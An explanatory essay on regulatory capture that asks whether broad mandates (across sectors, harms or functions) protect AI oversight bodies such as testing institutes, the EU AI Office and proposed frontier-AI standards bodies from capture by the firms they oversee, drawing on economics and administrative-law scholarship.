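# Whether Broad Mandates Protect AI Oversight Bodies from Industry Capture

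## Capture, mandates and AI oversight bodies

An AI oversight body is a public or publicly supervised organisation that tests AI systems, sets standards for them or regulates them. Some can fine a company or keep its product off the market. Others have no legal powers and depend on companies for access to their models. Both kinds deal with a small number of rich and technically expert firms, especially the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. This revives an old worry about regulatory capture, the term economists and political scientists use when a regulator ends up working for the industry it should be policing.

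A government that creates an oversight body also has to write its mandate, which specifies the firms it covers, the harms it must prevent and its duties. The mandate can be narrow, such as testing frontier models for security risks, or it can cover many industries, harms and duties. People who worry about capture disagree over whether a broad mandate makes it less likely. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "capture" and "broad".

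### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture is a repeated shift of a regulator's decisions away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry it regulates. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study of US policy by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, counts a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. A rule that serves the public isn't capture even if a company lobbied hard for it, and neither is a bad decision that an agency reaches without industry influence.

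Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They count a policy shift as capture only if the industry intended it and acted to bring it about. They require anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest specific enough that a critic could show it to be wrong, to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and to show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Carpenter and Moss concede that this standard may miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common.

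A decision that pleases the industry is far from enough to show capture. Every regulation moves money around, so a search for winners is, as the economist Roger Noll put it, "virtually certain to succeed". The agency may also have had good reasons for its decision. The law professor Nicholas Bagley told a US Senate subcommittee that the difficulty lies in knowing whether the agency would have done its job more zealously if the industry had left it alone. Bagley (2010) argued in *Protecting the Public Interest* that most of the time nobody can know. An agency that has not been captured therefore has no good way to prove it either.

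One well-known example of supposed industry influence has almost no evidence behind it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, then the US broadcasting regulator, refused to widen the band of frequencies open to radio stations. Scholars commonly attribute the refusal to the quiet influence of existing stations, which had an obvious interest in keeping competitors off the air. Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the evidence and, according to Moss and Carpenter's summary in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, found essentially nothing to show that broadcasters had pressured the commission. Broadcasters would not have needed to, because listeners and radio manufacturers wanted the same decision, which kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

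With AI, even the public-interest half of the test is hard to apply. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts about what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, and heard 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews and beneficial use in seven, but no other goal came up in more than four. A decision to relax testing before release could look like capture to someone who puts harm prevention first and like sensible policy to someone who puts innovation first. Most of the interviewees did not think that US policy at the time reflected capture, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

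### From life cycles to degrees

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave one of the first full accounts of regulatory capture in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). Bernstein thought that regulatory commissions go through a life cycle. Public anger leads to a commission's creation, and at first it regulates the industry with some energy. Then the public and the legislature lose interest. The commission settles into routine, comes to depend on the goodwill of the industry, which is the only group still paying attention, and eventually mostly protects the industry's position. In this account, capture doesn't require bribery, because the loss of other support is enough. Bernstein's main model was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railroads.

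In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler made the harsher claim that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry", which then has it designed and run for its own benefit. On this view, firms mainly want the state to protect them from competitors, and Stigler's examples included state weight limits for trucks and the licensing of occupations. The argument depends on firms having more reason to organise than the public does. The owner of a coal-fired power station has good reason to pay for lobbying. A person who would like cleaner air gains only a little from any campaign, and gains it whether or not she joins, so she probably doesn't join. Bagley grants that there are exceptions, such as the National Rifle Association, which represents a large and scattered group very successfully, but he finds ample support for the general pattern in the empirical literature.

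Stigler also told researchers to work out the purpose of a law from its effects. Carpenter and Moss object to this step because any benefit to industry then counts as proof that industry was behind the law.

During the 1970s and 1980s, the US Congress dismantled much of the industry-by-industry control of prices and entry that Stigler had in mind, and passed health, safety and environmental laws that applied across the economy. It was hard to argue that firms had acquired these laws when they were spending heavily to fight them. Attention moved to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened or gets the regulator to stop enforcing them. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared this kind of capture for AI, which would leave weak rules or none. Much of the public argument about AI still assumes Stigler's version, in which the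 leading companies welcome strict licensing because it keeps newcomers out. Both are possible, and a mandate that guards against one may not guard against the other.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree, rather than assuming that an agency is either captured or clean. They call capture weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace both it and the agency. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss due to capture, and *η* the lowest net benefit at which the regulation is still worth having. Capture is strong when *B* − *K* − *C* is below *η*, and weak otherwise. Suppose a rule brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, and *η* is zero. Capture that wastes 10 leaves a net gain of 30, so the rule is still worth keeping, but capture that wastes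 50 leaves the public worse off than with no rule. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common and strong capture is rare.

On this view, a broad mandate only has to reduce *C* by more than it reduces *B*, not make the agency immune to capture. It could reduce *B*, for instance, by leaving the agency with fewer people who understand the technology.

### How influence reaches a regulator

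Money and politics are the most familiar channel of capture. Firms donate to election campaigns, and legislators who want that support pressure the agency. Firms can also make threats, so an official who wants to act may hold back for fear of a lawsuit or political backlash.

Industry can also influence regulators less visibly through the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. An official who hopes for a job in the industry may go easy on it, and a former official who now works for a company has contacts at the regulator. In 2011 a member of the US telecommunications regulator left for a senior position at Comcast, a company it regulated, little more than a year after casting a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions. The timing looks bad, but it does not prove capture. Carpenter and Moss use a case of this kind to distinguish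 plausible capture from proven capture.

Regulators need facts that only the industry has, and the industry can choose which facts to supply, frame the question before anyone else does, or overwhelm the agency with documents. This is information capture, and it can work on officials who cannot be bribed. Regulators who spend their days with people from the industry, and perhaps admire them, may also come to see its problems as the industry does and sincerely believe that what helps it helps the public. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss accept it as a real mechanism but require the same standard of proof as for any other, so a change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if firms set out to produce it and it harmed the public.

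Industry seems to influence AI policy mainly through softer channels. Wei and colleagues found that experts most often cited agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues policymakers take up (15 of 17 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and the management of information (9). The revolving door was not among the channels they raised most often. These are the impressions of a small group, most of them in the United States, and they date from before most governments had much AI regulation to capture.

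Regulators can also suffer political capture, in which an agency's decisions follow the interests of the politicians or ministry above it, which may or may not match the industry's. During the 1980s, many observers thought that the US Environmental Protection Agency was putting industry first. Bagley attributes this in large measure to President Reagan's known preferences, and quotes two political scientists who wrote that the administration had "donated" the agency to industry. Political capture and industry capture can look identical from outside, but they call for different remedies. Spreading an agency's attention over many industries might dilute the influence of each one, but it would not obviously limit the influence of a president who chooses the agency's head.

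### Three ways for a mandate to be broad

Breadth of sector is the number of industries a body oversees. Germany's Federal Network Agency is a multi-sector regulator, covering electricity, gas, telecoms, post and railways. Breadth of harm is the number of kinds of damage a body must prevent. A body that tests AI models only for their use in cyberattacks and biological weapons is narrow in this respect, while enforcers of the European Union's AI Act must consider a wide range of harms to health, safety and fundamental rights. Breadth of function is the number of duties a body has, and the most important distinction is whether it must promote an industry as well as regulate it. The US Minerals Management Service had to encourage offshore oil drilling, collect revenue from it and keep it safe.

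Different kinds of breadth can have opposite effects on capture. Covering more industries may keep any one of them from dominating, but the body may know less about each. Covering more harms may bring in more outside groups who watch the body and complain when it slackens. It also creates goal ambiguity, the leeway staff have in deciding which of several goals comes first, and a well-organised industry can push for the order that suits it. A duty to promote the industry has neither of these benefits. Bagley distinguishes agencies with conflicting duties from those with many duties that mostly agree and authority over large parts of the economy. Agencies in the first group must favour one duty over another, and industry pressure easily determines which. Those in the second are, in his view, very hard for a single industry to capture. He puts the Minerals Management Service in the first group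 and the Environmental Protection Agency in the second. Both mandates could be called broad, so neither example alone shows how breadth in general affects capture.

The number of industries an AI regulator faces can depend on whom its rules bind. A regulator that covers AI in hospitals, banks and schools faces many industries with different interests if its rules apply to those institutions. If the rules apply to AI developers instead, it may in practice face only one industry, because the same few frontier developers may supply the models in all of those places.

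### The bodies at issue

Testing institutes examine models but have no power to compel anyone. Examples are Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, each company decides whether to give access to its models, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. CAISSI's independence from politicians is also in doubt because its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

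The second kind of oversight body is a regulator with legal powers. The main example is the European Commission, whose AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can fine developers, demand information from them and evaluate their models.

The third kind, a standards body funded mostly by the industry, exists only as a proposal. In July 2026 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one under federal oversight in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September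 the three companies were planning a version without government oversight and had not set out its enforcement powers. Such a body would be self-regulation, not public oversight, although it would do much of the same work. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the head of Cohere, a smaller rival, had already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, an accusation that closely matches Stigler's.

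Experts disagree about whether a broad mandate protects an AI oversight body from capture by the firms it oversees. Some argue that it does, because no single industry can dominate a body that deals with many. Others argue that a broad mandate spreads the body's expertise thin and leaves its staff more dependent on the companies for facts and methods. A third group thinks the mandate matters less than who funds the body, whether it can require access to the models, and how much control politicians have over its leaders.

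## The case that a broad mandate protects

People who think a broad mandate protects an agency from capture usually mean a mandate that covers many industries. They argue that an agency that oversees ten industries has less to gain from pleasing any one of them than an agency that oversees only one. Bagley holds a version of this view about agencies with authority over large parts of the economy.

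### Client agencies and narrow agencies

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson described the problem that a broad mandate might solve. He sorted agencies into four types according to who gains from a policy and who bears its costs. In the type he called client politics, the gains go to a small organised group and the costs are spread thinly over everyone else, so only the group has much reason to pay attention. If the gains and the costs both fall on organised groups, the groups fight each other, and the agency sits between them. The other two types cover policies that burden an organised group for the benefit of the public, and policies whose gains and costs are both widely spread.

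Wilson thought a client agency, which has to deal every day with a single organised group, would struggle to keep that group from influencing its work. Baker (2013) quotes him in *Antitrust Enforcement And Sectoral Regulation*: "Many do not succeed, a few do not even try".

Wilson's scheme suggests countering capture by making the agency answer to several organised groups with opposed interests. A mandate covering more industries helps in this way only if those industries want different things. Baker, who has worked at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), notes that even this single-sector regulator faces rival groups when an issue divides the communications industry. In 2011 AT&T tried to buy its competitor T-Mobile and lobbied the FCC hard. Baker thinks the FCC was well placed to resist, partly because another major wireless company had raised concerns. A parallel Justice Department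 review also gave the FCC access to the kind of information that companies hand over only when compelled.

The law professor Jonathan Macey asked why some agencies are narrow. Legislators who delegate power to an agency worry that it will drift from what they intended, and they can use its structure to prevent this. Introducing Macey's 1992 article in *The Economics and Politics of Administrative Law and Procedures*, Spiller and Ferejohn (1992) explain that one structural choice is whether the agency regulates one industry or several. Macey conjectured that when one interest group dominates the making of the law, "the resulting administrative agency will be a single interest-group agency". A lobby at the height of its power can't count on keeping the legislature's attention, so it can use a narrow agency to make its influence last.

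If Macey is right, industries seem to believe that narrow agencies are easier to control, which is some support for broad mandates. Macey's account also makes the historical record harder to interpret. Even if narrowness had no effect, narrow agencies would still favour their industries more often than broad ones, because the industries that obtained them were already powerful. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, calls it a fundamental lesson of this literature that bureaucratic structure is "endogenous", meaning a product of politics. Comparing narrow and broad agencies therefore can't show, on its own, what would happen if a legislature widened a narrow agency's mandate.

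Macey's conjecture gives a reason to ask who wants a narrow body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a Standards Authority that would deal only with frontier AI, as one would expect if the industry designed its own overseer. But this is weak evidence of an attempt at capture, because people with no stake in the companies also favour specialised bodies for their expertise.

The legal scholar Rachel Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010) discusses how to design agencies that face pressure from one side only, with consumer regulators as the main example. Barkow supports breadth in one cautious sentence, which says that broad jurisdictions "may be helpful" because they make an agency more likely to resist any one interest group. She cites only Macey for this. Like Bagley, she warns against conflicting duties, and she gives far more space to other safeguards,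 such as independent funding.

### Utility regulators and the fear of precedent

The claim is stronger in advice on regulating utilities. Developing countries that were privatising electricity, water and telecoms had to decide whether to give each industry its own regulator. In the World Bank's *Utility Regulators* (1997), Warrick Smith argued for agencies that cover everything from power to water to transport, on the grounds that they reduce the risk of both industry and political capture. Smith said they also pool scarce experts, apply more consistent rules, and cope better when utilities enter one another's markets.

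Schwartz and Satola's 2000 World Bank paper on telecommunications law contains a similar list, which *Single-Sector Versus Multi-Sector Regulatory Framework* reproduces. They briefly suggest that a regulator with several sectors can more easily prevent groups from one industry from taking over its rule-making.

The sources say more about political capture. Each utility industry usually has a line ministry, the government department responsible for it. A regulator for electricity alone has to work with the energy ministry, while a regulator for several industries deals with several ministries and, in Smith's view, is beholden to none of them.

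Schwartz and Satola add that regulated companies will help defend a regulator that covers several industries because they fear precedents. Suppose a minister facing an election presses the regulator to hold electricity prices below the cost of supply. If the same regulator sets prices for water and telecoms, companies in those industries can expect similar treatment before the next election, so they have a reason to object now, even though the decision doesn't apply to them. A regulator for electricity alone could count only on the electricity companies for support.

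In this form, the precedent mechanism protects companies from politicians. Defenders of broad mandates also need it to work against favours to companies, where it is much less reliable. If the regulator lets electricity companies overcharge, water and telecoms companies may object because they buy electricity. But they would like to overcharge too, so the precedent also gives them a reason to welcome the decision. The same is true of lighter inspections and longer deadlines. If a frontier developer won an exemption from pre-release testing, makers of medical software under the same agency might be glad to cite it.

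Defenders of broad mandates can base their argument on the agency's caution instead of other industries' resistance. If a favour to one industry leads nine others to request the same treatment, a broad agency has much more reason than a narrow one to refuse the first request. This seems plausible for favours that are easy to see and copy, such as a generous price formula. It is less convincing for technical favours, which an agency can grant on grounds that apply to nobody else. Deciding that one AI model doesn't need a particular test would often be a favour of this kind.

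Schwartz and Satola's table lists arguments, not measurements, and it also includes capture among the disadvantages of multi-sector regulators. *Single-Sector Versus Multi-Sector Regulatory Framework* itself concludes that capture often depends on the legal framework and political realities.

### Rivals, survival and daily contact

A broad mandate helps most directly when the regulated industries check one another. Gas and electricity companies compete for some of the same customers, so a rule that favours one can hurt the other. An agency that regulates both will hear from a well-funded and well-informed opponent whenever it favours either industry too much. Public-interest groups can rarely provide this kind of opposition. Barkow cites one study that found businesses took part in rule-making about twice as much as public-interest groups did.

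Rivals can also settle their differences in ways that harm the public. According to Baker, the FCC's rule-making is partly an attempt to work out a bargain among interest groups, and such bargains may not serve the public, especially if some of the people affected have no effective voice. The agency has also been accused of favoring one rival over another. Critics say it regulated cable television in the 1960s and 1970s to protect broadcasters, although it was responsible for both.

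The most useful opponents of AI developers' lobbying would probably be the companies that buy their models. A bank or hospital that is liable when a model fails wants to know how the model did in testing, and it can afford lawyers and engineers to demand the results. If an oversight body also regulated banks and hospitals, it would hear from them regularly. They would help less with dangers that fall mainly on outsiders, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, because a bank has little more reason to lobby about those than any member of the public.

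Breadth also makes an agency less dependent on any one industry. If an agency regulates a single industry and that industry shrinks by half, the agency has half as much to regulate and may lose funding and staff. An agency that regulates ten industries of equal size would lose only a twentieth of its work if one of them shrank by half. Officials at the narrow agency therefore have their own reasons to avoid rules that might shrink the industry, even if nobody lobbies them, while officials at the broad agency have less to fear from such rules. Officials at the broad agency may also have more industries in which to look for their next job, though it isn't obvious that this makes them tougher.

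A shared fate can also work in the public's favor. One bad accident can ruin an industry that depends on public confidence, so an agency that wants the industry to last has a reason to prevent accidents. The shared-fate argument also fits a declining industry better than a booming one. The regulator of a fast-growing industry such as AI has little reason to fear that its work will disappear, but it may be tempted to grow along with the industry.

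The defenders' remaining argument is that a broad mandate protects against cultural capture by reducing officials' contact with any one industry. Policy Exchange's *Capture of independent sectoral regulators* (2013) attributes this kind of capture to the "sheer weight of engagement" with one industry.

The effect may show up in a regulator's priorities before it shows up in any decision. Some people believe it affected Oftel, Britain's former telecoms regulator. Oftel put more priority on letting rivals resell the services of BT, the dominant company, than on giving them access to BT's local lines. Access to the lines would have been a bigger challenge to BT.

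Baker saw a related difference between the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law across most of the economy. Large communications companies are in what Baker calls "repeated play" with the FCC and pay staff in Washington to follow its work. Most companies, even large ones, treat their dealings with the competition agencies as occasional. Baker found that politics mattered more at the FCC and thought repeated play was one reason. Another reason he gave, unrelated to breadth, is that the FTC mostly decides cases and behaves more like a court, while the FCC mostly writes rules and behaves more like a legislature.

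Staff who deal with ten industries hear ten accounts of what is reasonable, which should make them less likely to adopt any one industry's view. But nearly all of those accounts come from companies. The economist John Kay, quoted by Policy Exchange, observed that few members of the public contact a regulator, and adding industries to its mandate does not change that. If companies in all ten industries think inspections are a waste of time, the regulator will hear that view from every industry it oversees.

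### An agency with ten industries

A broad mandate might reduce any one industry's share of an agency's contacts with outsiders. Suppose a narrow agency has 1,000 such contacts a year, counting meetings, calls and letters. Companies in the industry it regulates account for 900 of them, or 90%, and the rest come from consumer groups, academics and members of the public. If a government merges ten such agencies, each regulating a different industry, the new agency has 10,000 contacts a year. Each industry still accounts for 900, which is now 9% of the total.

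The agency then proposes a safety rule for one of the industries and receives 200 written comments. Companies in that industry have a lot at stake and send 180 of them. Companies in the other nine industries send none, because the rule doesn't affect them. The industry's share of the comments is 90%, the same as it would have been at the narrow agency.

The industry has lost influence over the agency as a whole. It is now one of ten when the agency sets its priorities, divides its budget or chooses its senior staff, and it can no longer expect officials to see things mainly from its point of view. But it keeps its influence over this particular decision, for which it still supplies most of the facts and nearly all of the argument. The merger has removed much of the danger if capture works through the agency's general sympathies, but may have changed very little if capture works through control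 of information on each rule. Baker thinks that capture threatens the FCC mainly when the industry can manage the agency's information.

Defenders of broad mandates can reply that the influence of comments depends on who reads them, not on how many each side submits. The head of a broad agency spends most of the year on other industries and can risk annoying the AI industry. Staff who have heard other industries predict that a safety rule would ruin them may also be better at judging the same prediction from AI companies.

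Whether a broad mandate protects an agency depends on how the agency organises its work. Multi-sector regulators commonly have separate departments for industries such as water, energy and telecoms. The department that drafts a rule may still get 90% of its contacts from one industry, as a single-industry regulator might. Senior officials have a wider view, but they see the rule late and rely on the department to explain it.

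The defenders can also point out that the other industries won't always stay silent. Suppose the industry asks for an exemption, and companies in each of the other nine send 20 comments because they expect the decision to set a precedent, bringing the total to 380. If the other nine oppose the exemption, the industry's 180 comments are only 47% of the total, and it faces opponents with money and expertise. If they support it because they want exemptions of their own, 360 comments (95%) favour it, and the agency faces more one-sided pressure than it did before the merger.

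The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, Barkow's main case study, came close to this unfavourable outcome. Congress created it in 1972 to cover about ten thousand kinds of product and more than a million producers and sellers, so no single industry made up much of its work. The law let outsiders offer to draft safety standards, in the hope that consumer groups would take part. Drafting was expensive, and companies with money at stake came to dominate it. Industry representatives then challenged most of the commission's rules in court and won. The commission issued only one safety standard in its first five years, for swimming pool slides, and seven in its first ten.

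Barkow presents the commission as an example of capture, but she blames its failure mainly on a lack of money and staff. Its budget fell by 60% after inflation between 1975 and 1990. By Baker's reasoning, when Congress underfunds an agency at industry's request, it is a sign that industry has captured Congress, not the agency. The case therefore doesn't show that a broad mandate is useless against capture, but it does show that covering many industries is not enough when their interests don't conflict. Ladder makers, for example, had no reason to want stricter rules for pool slides.

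## The case that a broad mandate weakens oversight

Opponents of broad mandates argue that breadth makes capture more likely, because an agency that spreads its staff thinly ends up relying on the firms it regulates to understand their industries. Even an agency that keeps its distance from those industries can give way to them if none of its staff know enough to dispute what companies tell it.

### Specialists and the power to check

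The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole listed reasons for dividing regulatory work among several agencies in *Regulatory Institutions*, the closing discussion of their 2000 book on telecoms competition. Regulators who deal with a single industry learn its technology better, and a focused mission makes them easier to motivate. Laffont and Tirole also wrote that splitting tasks may inhibit capture. *Single-Sector Versus Multi-Sector Regulatory Framework* points out that they meant several agencies sharing one industry, not a separate regulator for each industry. For instance, if one agency set prices and another set targets for expanding the network, a company would have to win over both.

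Laffont and Tirole compared industry regulators with competition authorities, which cover the whole economy. They thought competition authorities coped better with cases that turn on qualitative evidence, such as price fixing, than with cases that need detailed figures, such as what a phone company may charge a rival for using its network. They gave three reasons why industry regulators are more at ease with the figures: these regulators specialise, have long relationships with the firms, and have larger professional staffs that collect data all the time. A broad agency could also have the last two advantages if the legislature paid for them.

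Some skills don't transfer between industries. Schwartz and Satola's World Bank paper lists this as a disadvantage of multi-sector regulators, because an expert on one sector's tariffs may be unable to handle similar questions in another, and few other sectors need a radio-frequency engineer. An AI regulator would probably have the same problem. A lawyer could move from banking cases to hospital cases fairly easily, but it would be harder to replace someone who can tell whether a test would reveal a model's ability to plan a cyberattack.

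The CAE, a council of economists that advises the French government, says that a broad mandate limits capture but leaves the regulator with less understanding of each sector. Opponents of broad mandates argue that this loss of understanding is itself a cause of capture. The economist Calabria argues that special interests have the most influence when an issue is so complex that regulators need the industry's help to understand it.

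A developer might tell a regulator that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, and submit its own test results. If the tests included only the most obvious requests, an official who can rerun them may discover this. An official who lacks that ability may suspect it but has no grounds for disputing the results. The official could reject them anyway, but courts tend to overturn decisions that an agency cannot justify, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission found. The official could also hire a consultant, but the consultant may well have learned the subject at the same company.

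A legislature could change this by putting the burden of proof on the developer, so that a model stays off the market until the regulator is satisfied. A regulator that didn't understand a model would then delay it instead of approving it. But the regulator would still be unable to tell good evidence from bad, so a company that submitted a long enough report would probably get approval eventually.

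Officials can also give way to industry without noticing. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, explains how information capture affects people who sincerely want to protect the public. People judge how likely something is by the examples that come to mind most easily, so an official whose examples come mostly from industry gradually adopts its view of the problem. The law professor Wendy Wagner describes a further problem, which she calls "filter failure". US agencies must by law respond to every significant comment on a proposed rule, so they can't shut out a flood of comments while they form their own view.

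Shapiro reports figures that Wagner and two colleagues collected on 39 Environmental Protection Agency rules about hazardous air pollutants. On average, businesses sent 81% of the comments on each rule. Before the agency published a proposal, it had an average of 84 informal contacts per rule with businesses and 0.7 with public-interest groups. Most of the changes the agency then made favoured industry, and it weakened rules in more places when industry sent more comments.

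This is suggestive, but a badly drafted rule would also attract more comments and need more changes. Shapiro acknowledges that other studies could not confirm that industry benefits from its dominance of the process. The Environmental Protection Agency oversees many industries, so a broad mandate evidently doesn't prevent one-sided information. But without a narrow agency for comparison, the figures can't show that the broad mandate made it worse.

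The effect of a broad mandate also depends on funding. An agency with ten industries and ten times the staff has as many specialists for each industry as a narrow agency would. Lee makes roughly this point in *Beyond Agency Core Mission* (2016), arguing that critics who say extra duties spread an agency too thin should ask Congress for a bigger budget, not a smaller mandate. In practice, Congress often adds the duties without the budget. Shapiro and Rena Steinzor found that, of the five largest US health and safety agencies, only the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received significant budget increases since 1980, and those were for approving new drugs faster. The agencies' responsibilities had grown substantially over the same period. Such underfunding is the best practical reason to worry about breadth, although a legislature can underfund a narrow agency too.

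### When the experts think like the industry

One objection is that expertise can bring capture with it. Laffont and Tirole concede that industry-specific regulators may collude with their industry more easily. They also note that expertise comes partly from a long relationship with the firms, so the most expert regulators may be at greatest risk of capture.

Those who favour specialists can answer that a generalist hears from the same people and is less able to contradict them. A specialist who leans towards the industry still knows which questions would embarrass it, and a new agency head or a critical press can push that specialist to ask them. The same pressure won't work on a generalist who doesn't know what to ask.

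Oversight bodies can also seek expertise elsewhere. The conclusion to the Tobin Project's volume on preventing capture lists two ways to do this. An agency can cultivate diverse and independent experts, and it can give some of its staff the standing job of devil's advocate. Both seem sensible, and neither requires a narrow mandate. But the first works only where independent experts exist. Some university toxicologists have never worked for a chemical company, but most people who have trained or tested the most capable AI models did so at the companies that own them or with those companies' permission. A narrow AI body would therefore need specialists more than most regulators do, and would have more trouble finding ones without industry ties.

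### One regulator to win over

Schwartz and Satola listed capture among the disadvantages of a multi-sector regulator. They worried that a dominant company or ministry might capture the whole body, not just the part that regulates its own sector. They added that a failure by the regulator spreads to other sectors, and that the regulator might apply a precedent from one sector to another where it doesn't fit.

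Merging regulators can make it much more likely that every industry's regulator is captured at once, even though merging doesn't by itself increase the average amount of capture. If ten single-industry regulators each have a one-in-ten chance of being captured, independently of the rest, then on average one industry has a captured regulator, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If a merged regulator also has a one-in-ten chance of being captured, the average is still one industry, but the chance that all ten are affected rises to one in ten, because capture now affects either every industry or none.

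People who think breadth makes an agency harder to capture will expect the merged regulator's chance of capture to be lower than one in ten, and may accept that risk. Opponents reply that total failure is worse than ten separate failures. When one of ten regulators is captured, the other nine provide experienced officials to repair it and a standard of comparison that would be missing if there were only one regulator.

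It is less clear why capture would spread through the whole body. An electricity company that has won over the regulator wants higher electricity prices, but has no particular interest in raising water prices. Political capture spreads more easily, because a minister who chooses the agency's head gains influence over every department. So the warning about a dominant ministry is more convincing than the one about a dominant company, at least for ordinary utilities.

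AI may be an exception, because one frontier developer could dominate every sector a broad AI regulator covers and lobby each department in turn.

Schwartz and Satola suggested having strong sector departments under a central decision-making body so that the regulator wouldn't apply precedents where they don't belong. This would also preserve specialist knowledge, though each department would again hear mostly from one industry.

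### More interests at the door

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, uses public choice economics to object to a central AI regulator. This approach treats a regulator as a collection of people with their own incentives: officials who write rules, lobbyists who try to influence them and politicians who supervise. It predicts the likely effects of regulation rather than the effects its drafters hope for.

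Ball accepts the usual account of capture, including that regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know more than they do. He worries more about teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and media companies, whose income AI threatens and who together make up some of the most powerful lobbies in American politics. A general-purpose regulator would give them all a single "legal chokepoint" at which to slow AI down. They might, for example, ask for a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's own work. Ball thinks legislators should settle such conflicts openly, and that a technical-looking agency gives them an excuse not to.

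He played down the risk that developers would seek rules to keep out competitors, because technology companies had rarely done so in recent decades. That assumption was easier to defend in April 2025 than it is now, when three leading developers are reportedly planning their own standards body.

The interest groups that alarm Ball are mostly the same ones that defenders of broad mandates rely on to keep developers in check. Which side is right depends on what those groups want. Hospitals that demand better evidence of a model's reliability would be a useful check on developers. Lawyers who want to review every AI-drafted contract would protect their fees without reducing the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons. An agency could satisfy lobbyists for both lawyers and developers by being strict about contracts and lax about weapons.

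A narrow legal purpose would keep many of these groups from seeking protection through the agency, because an agency that may consider only catastrophic misuse has no power to protect lawyers' fees. But the groups can evidently still lobby legislatures without an AI regulator, since Ball's example of a professional-review rule is a bill in the Nevada Senate.

Under Ball's alternative, a government commission would license several competing private regulators, and developers could choose to join one. Each regulator would set technical standards and audit its members every year. In return, members would get protection from tort liability, so victims couldn't sue them for damages when a user misused a model. Members that acted recklessly or deceitfully would lose this protection. The commission's job would be deliberately narrow. It could investigate private regulators and revoke their licences,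 but it would have no broad power to make rules, and the law would forbid it to consider anything beyond the harms that the liability protection covers, chiefly physical injury and loss of property.

Developers would have a reason to join the most lenient regulator. Ball's safeguard is that when a private regulator loses its licence, every developer it certified loses its protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. He calls this a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use. If a commission could punish one negligent private regulator only by exposing several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits, it would have strong reasons not to act. Ball also expects some of the private regulators' staff to come from frontier developers, perhaps while still invested in them. He suggests making them sell their holdings, keeping recent industry employees off the boards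 and capping the share of staff with an industry background. These rules are sensible, but they would be just as useful at a public agency.

### The duty that nobody can count

A body with many duties may also neglect the ones whose results are hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the theory behind this for employers and workers. They observed that when someone has several tasks, rewards both encourage effort and determine which tasks receive it. If schools pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers may stop teaching what the tests leave out, such as curiosity or good writing.

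A safety inspector might have two tasks: completing checklists, which the agency can count, and looking for dangers that no checklist covers, which it can't measure. An hour of either task is equally tiring, however the inspector divides the time. If the agency pays a bonus for each hour's worth of checklists, an hour of searching earns no bonus, so the inspector will spend every hour on checklists, however small the bonus is.

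Suppose the first 20 hours of checklists each week are worth 3 points an hour to the public, further hours of checklists are worth 1, and searching is always worth 2. The best 40-hour week is 20 hours of each, which produces 100 points. With the bonus, the inspector spends all 40 hours on checklists and produces 80. On a flat salary, the inspector might slack a little and do 18 hours of each, which still produces 90. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract for this reason, even when the employer can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

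Legislators and journalists judge agencies by what they can count. An AI oversight body can report how many models it tested, but it can't easily report how likely its tests were to catch a danger that nobody had thought of. Companies would have little reason to complain about a regulator that ran many shallow tests, so they could benefit from the lack of deeper testing without lobbying for it. This wouldn't be capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, but the public would be no safer than if it were.

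Lee gives examples of agencies that put their original job ahead of conflicting duties. The US Forest Service treated timber production as its main purpose and wildlife conservation as outside it. Before the mortgage crisis of the late 2000s, federal banking agencies concentrated on keeping banks sound and did not see protecting borrowers as part of their core mission. In these cases, whether the duties conflict matters more than how many there are. Lee points out that an agency can take on related duties with little extra effort, because work on one helps with the others, but that the FDA would be very poorly suited to an unrelated duty such as regulating shareholder votes.

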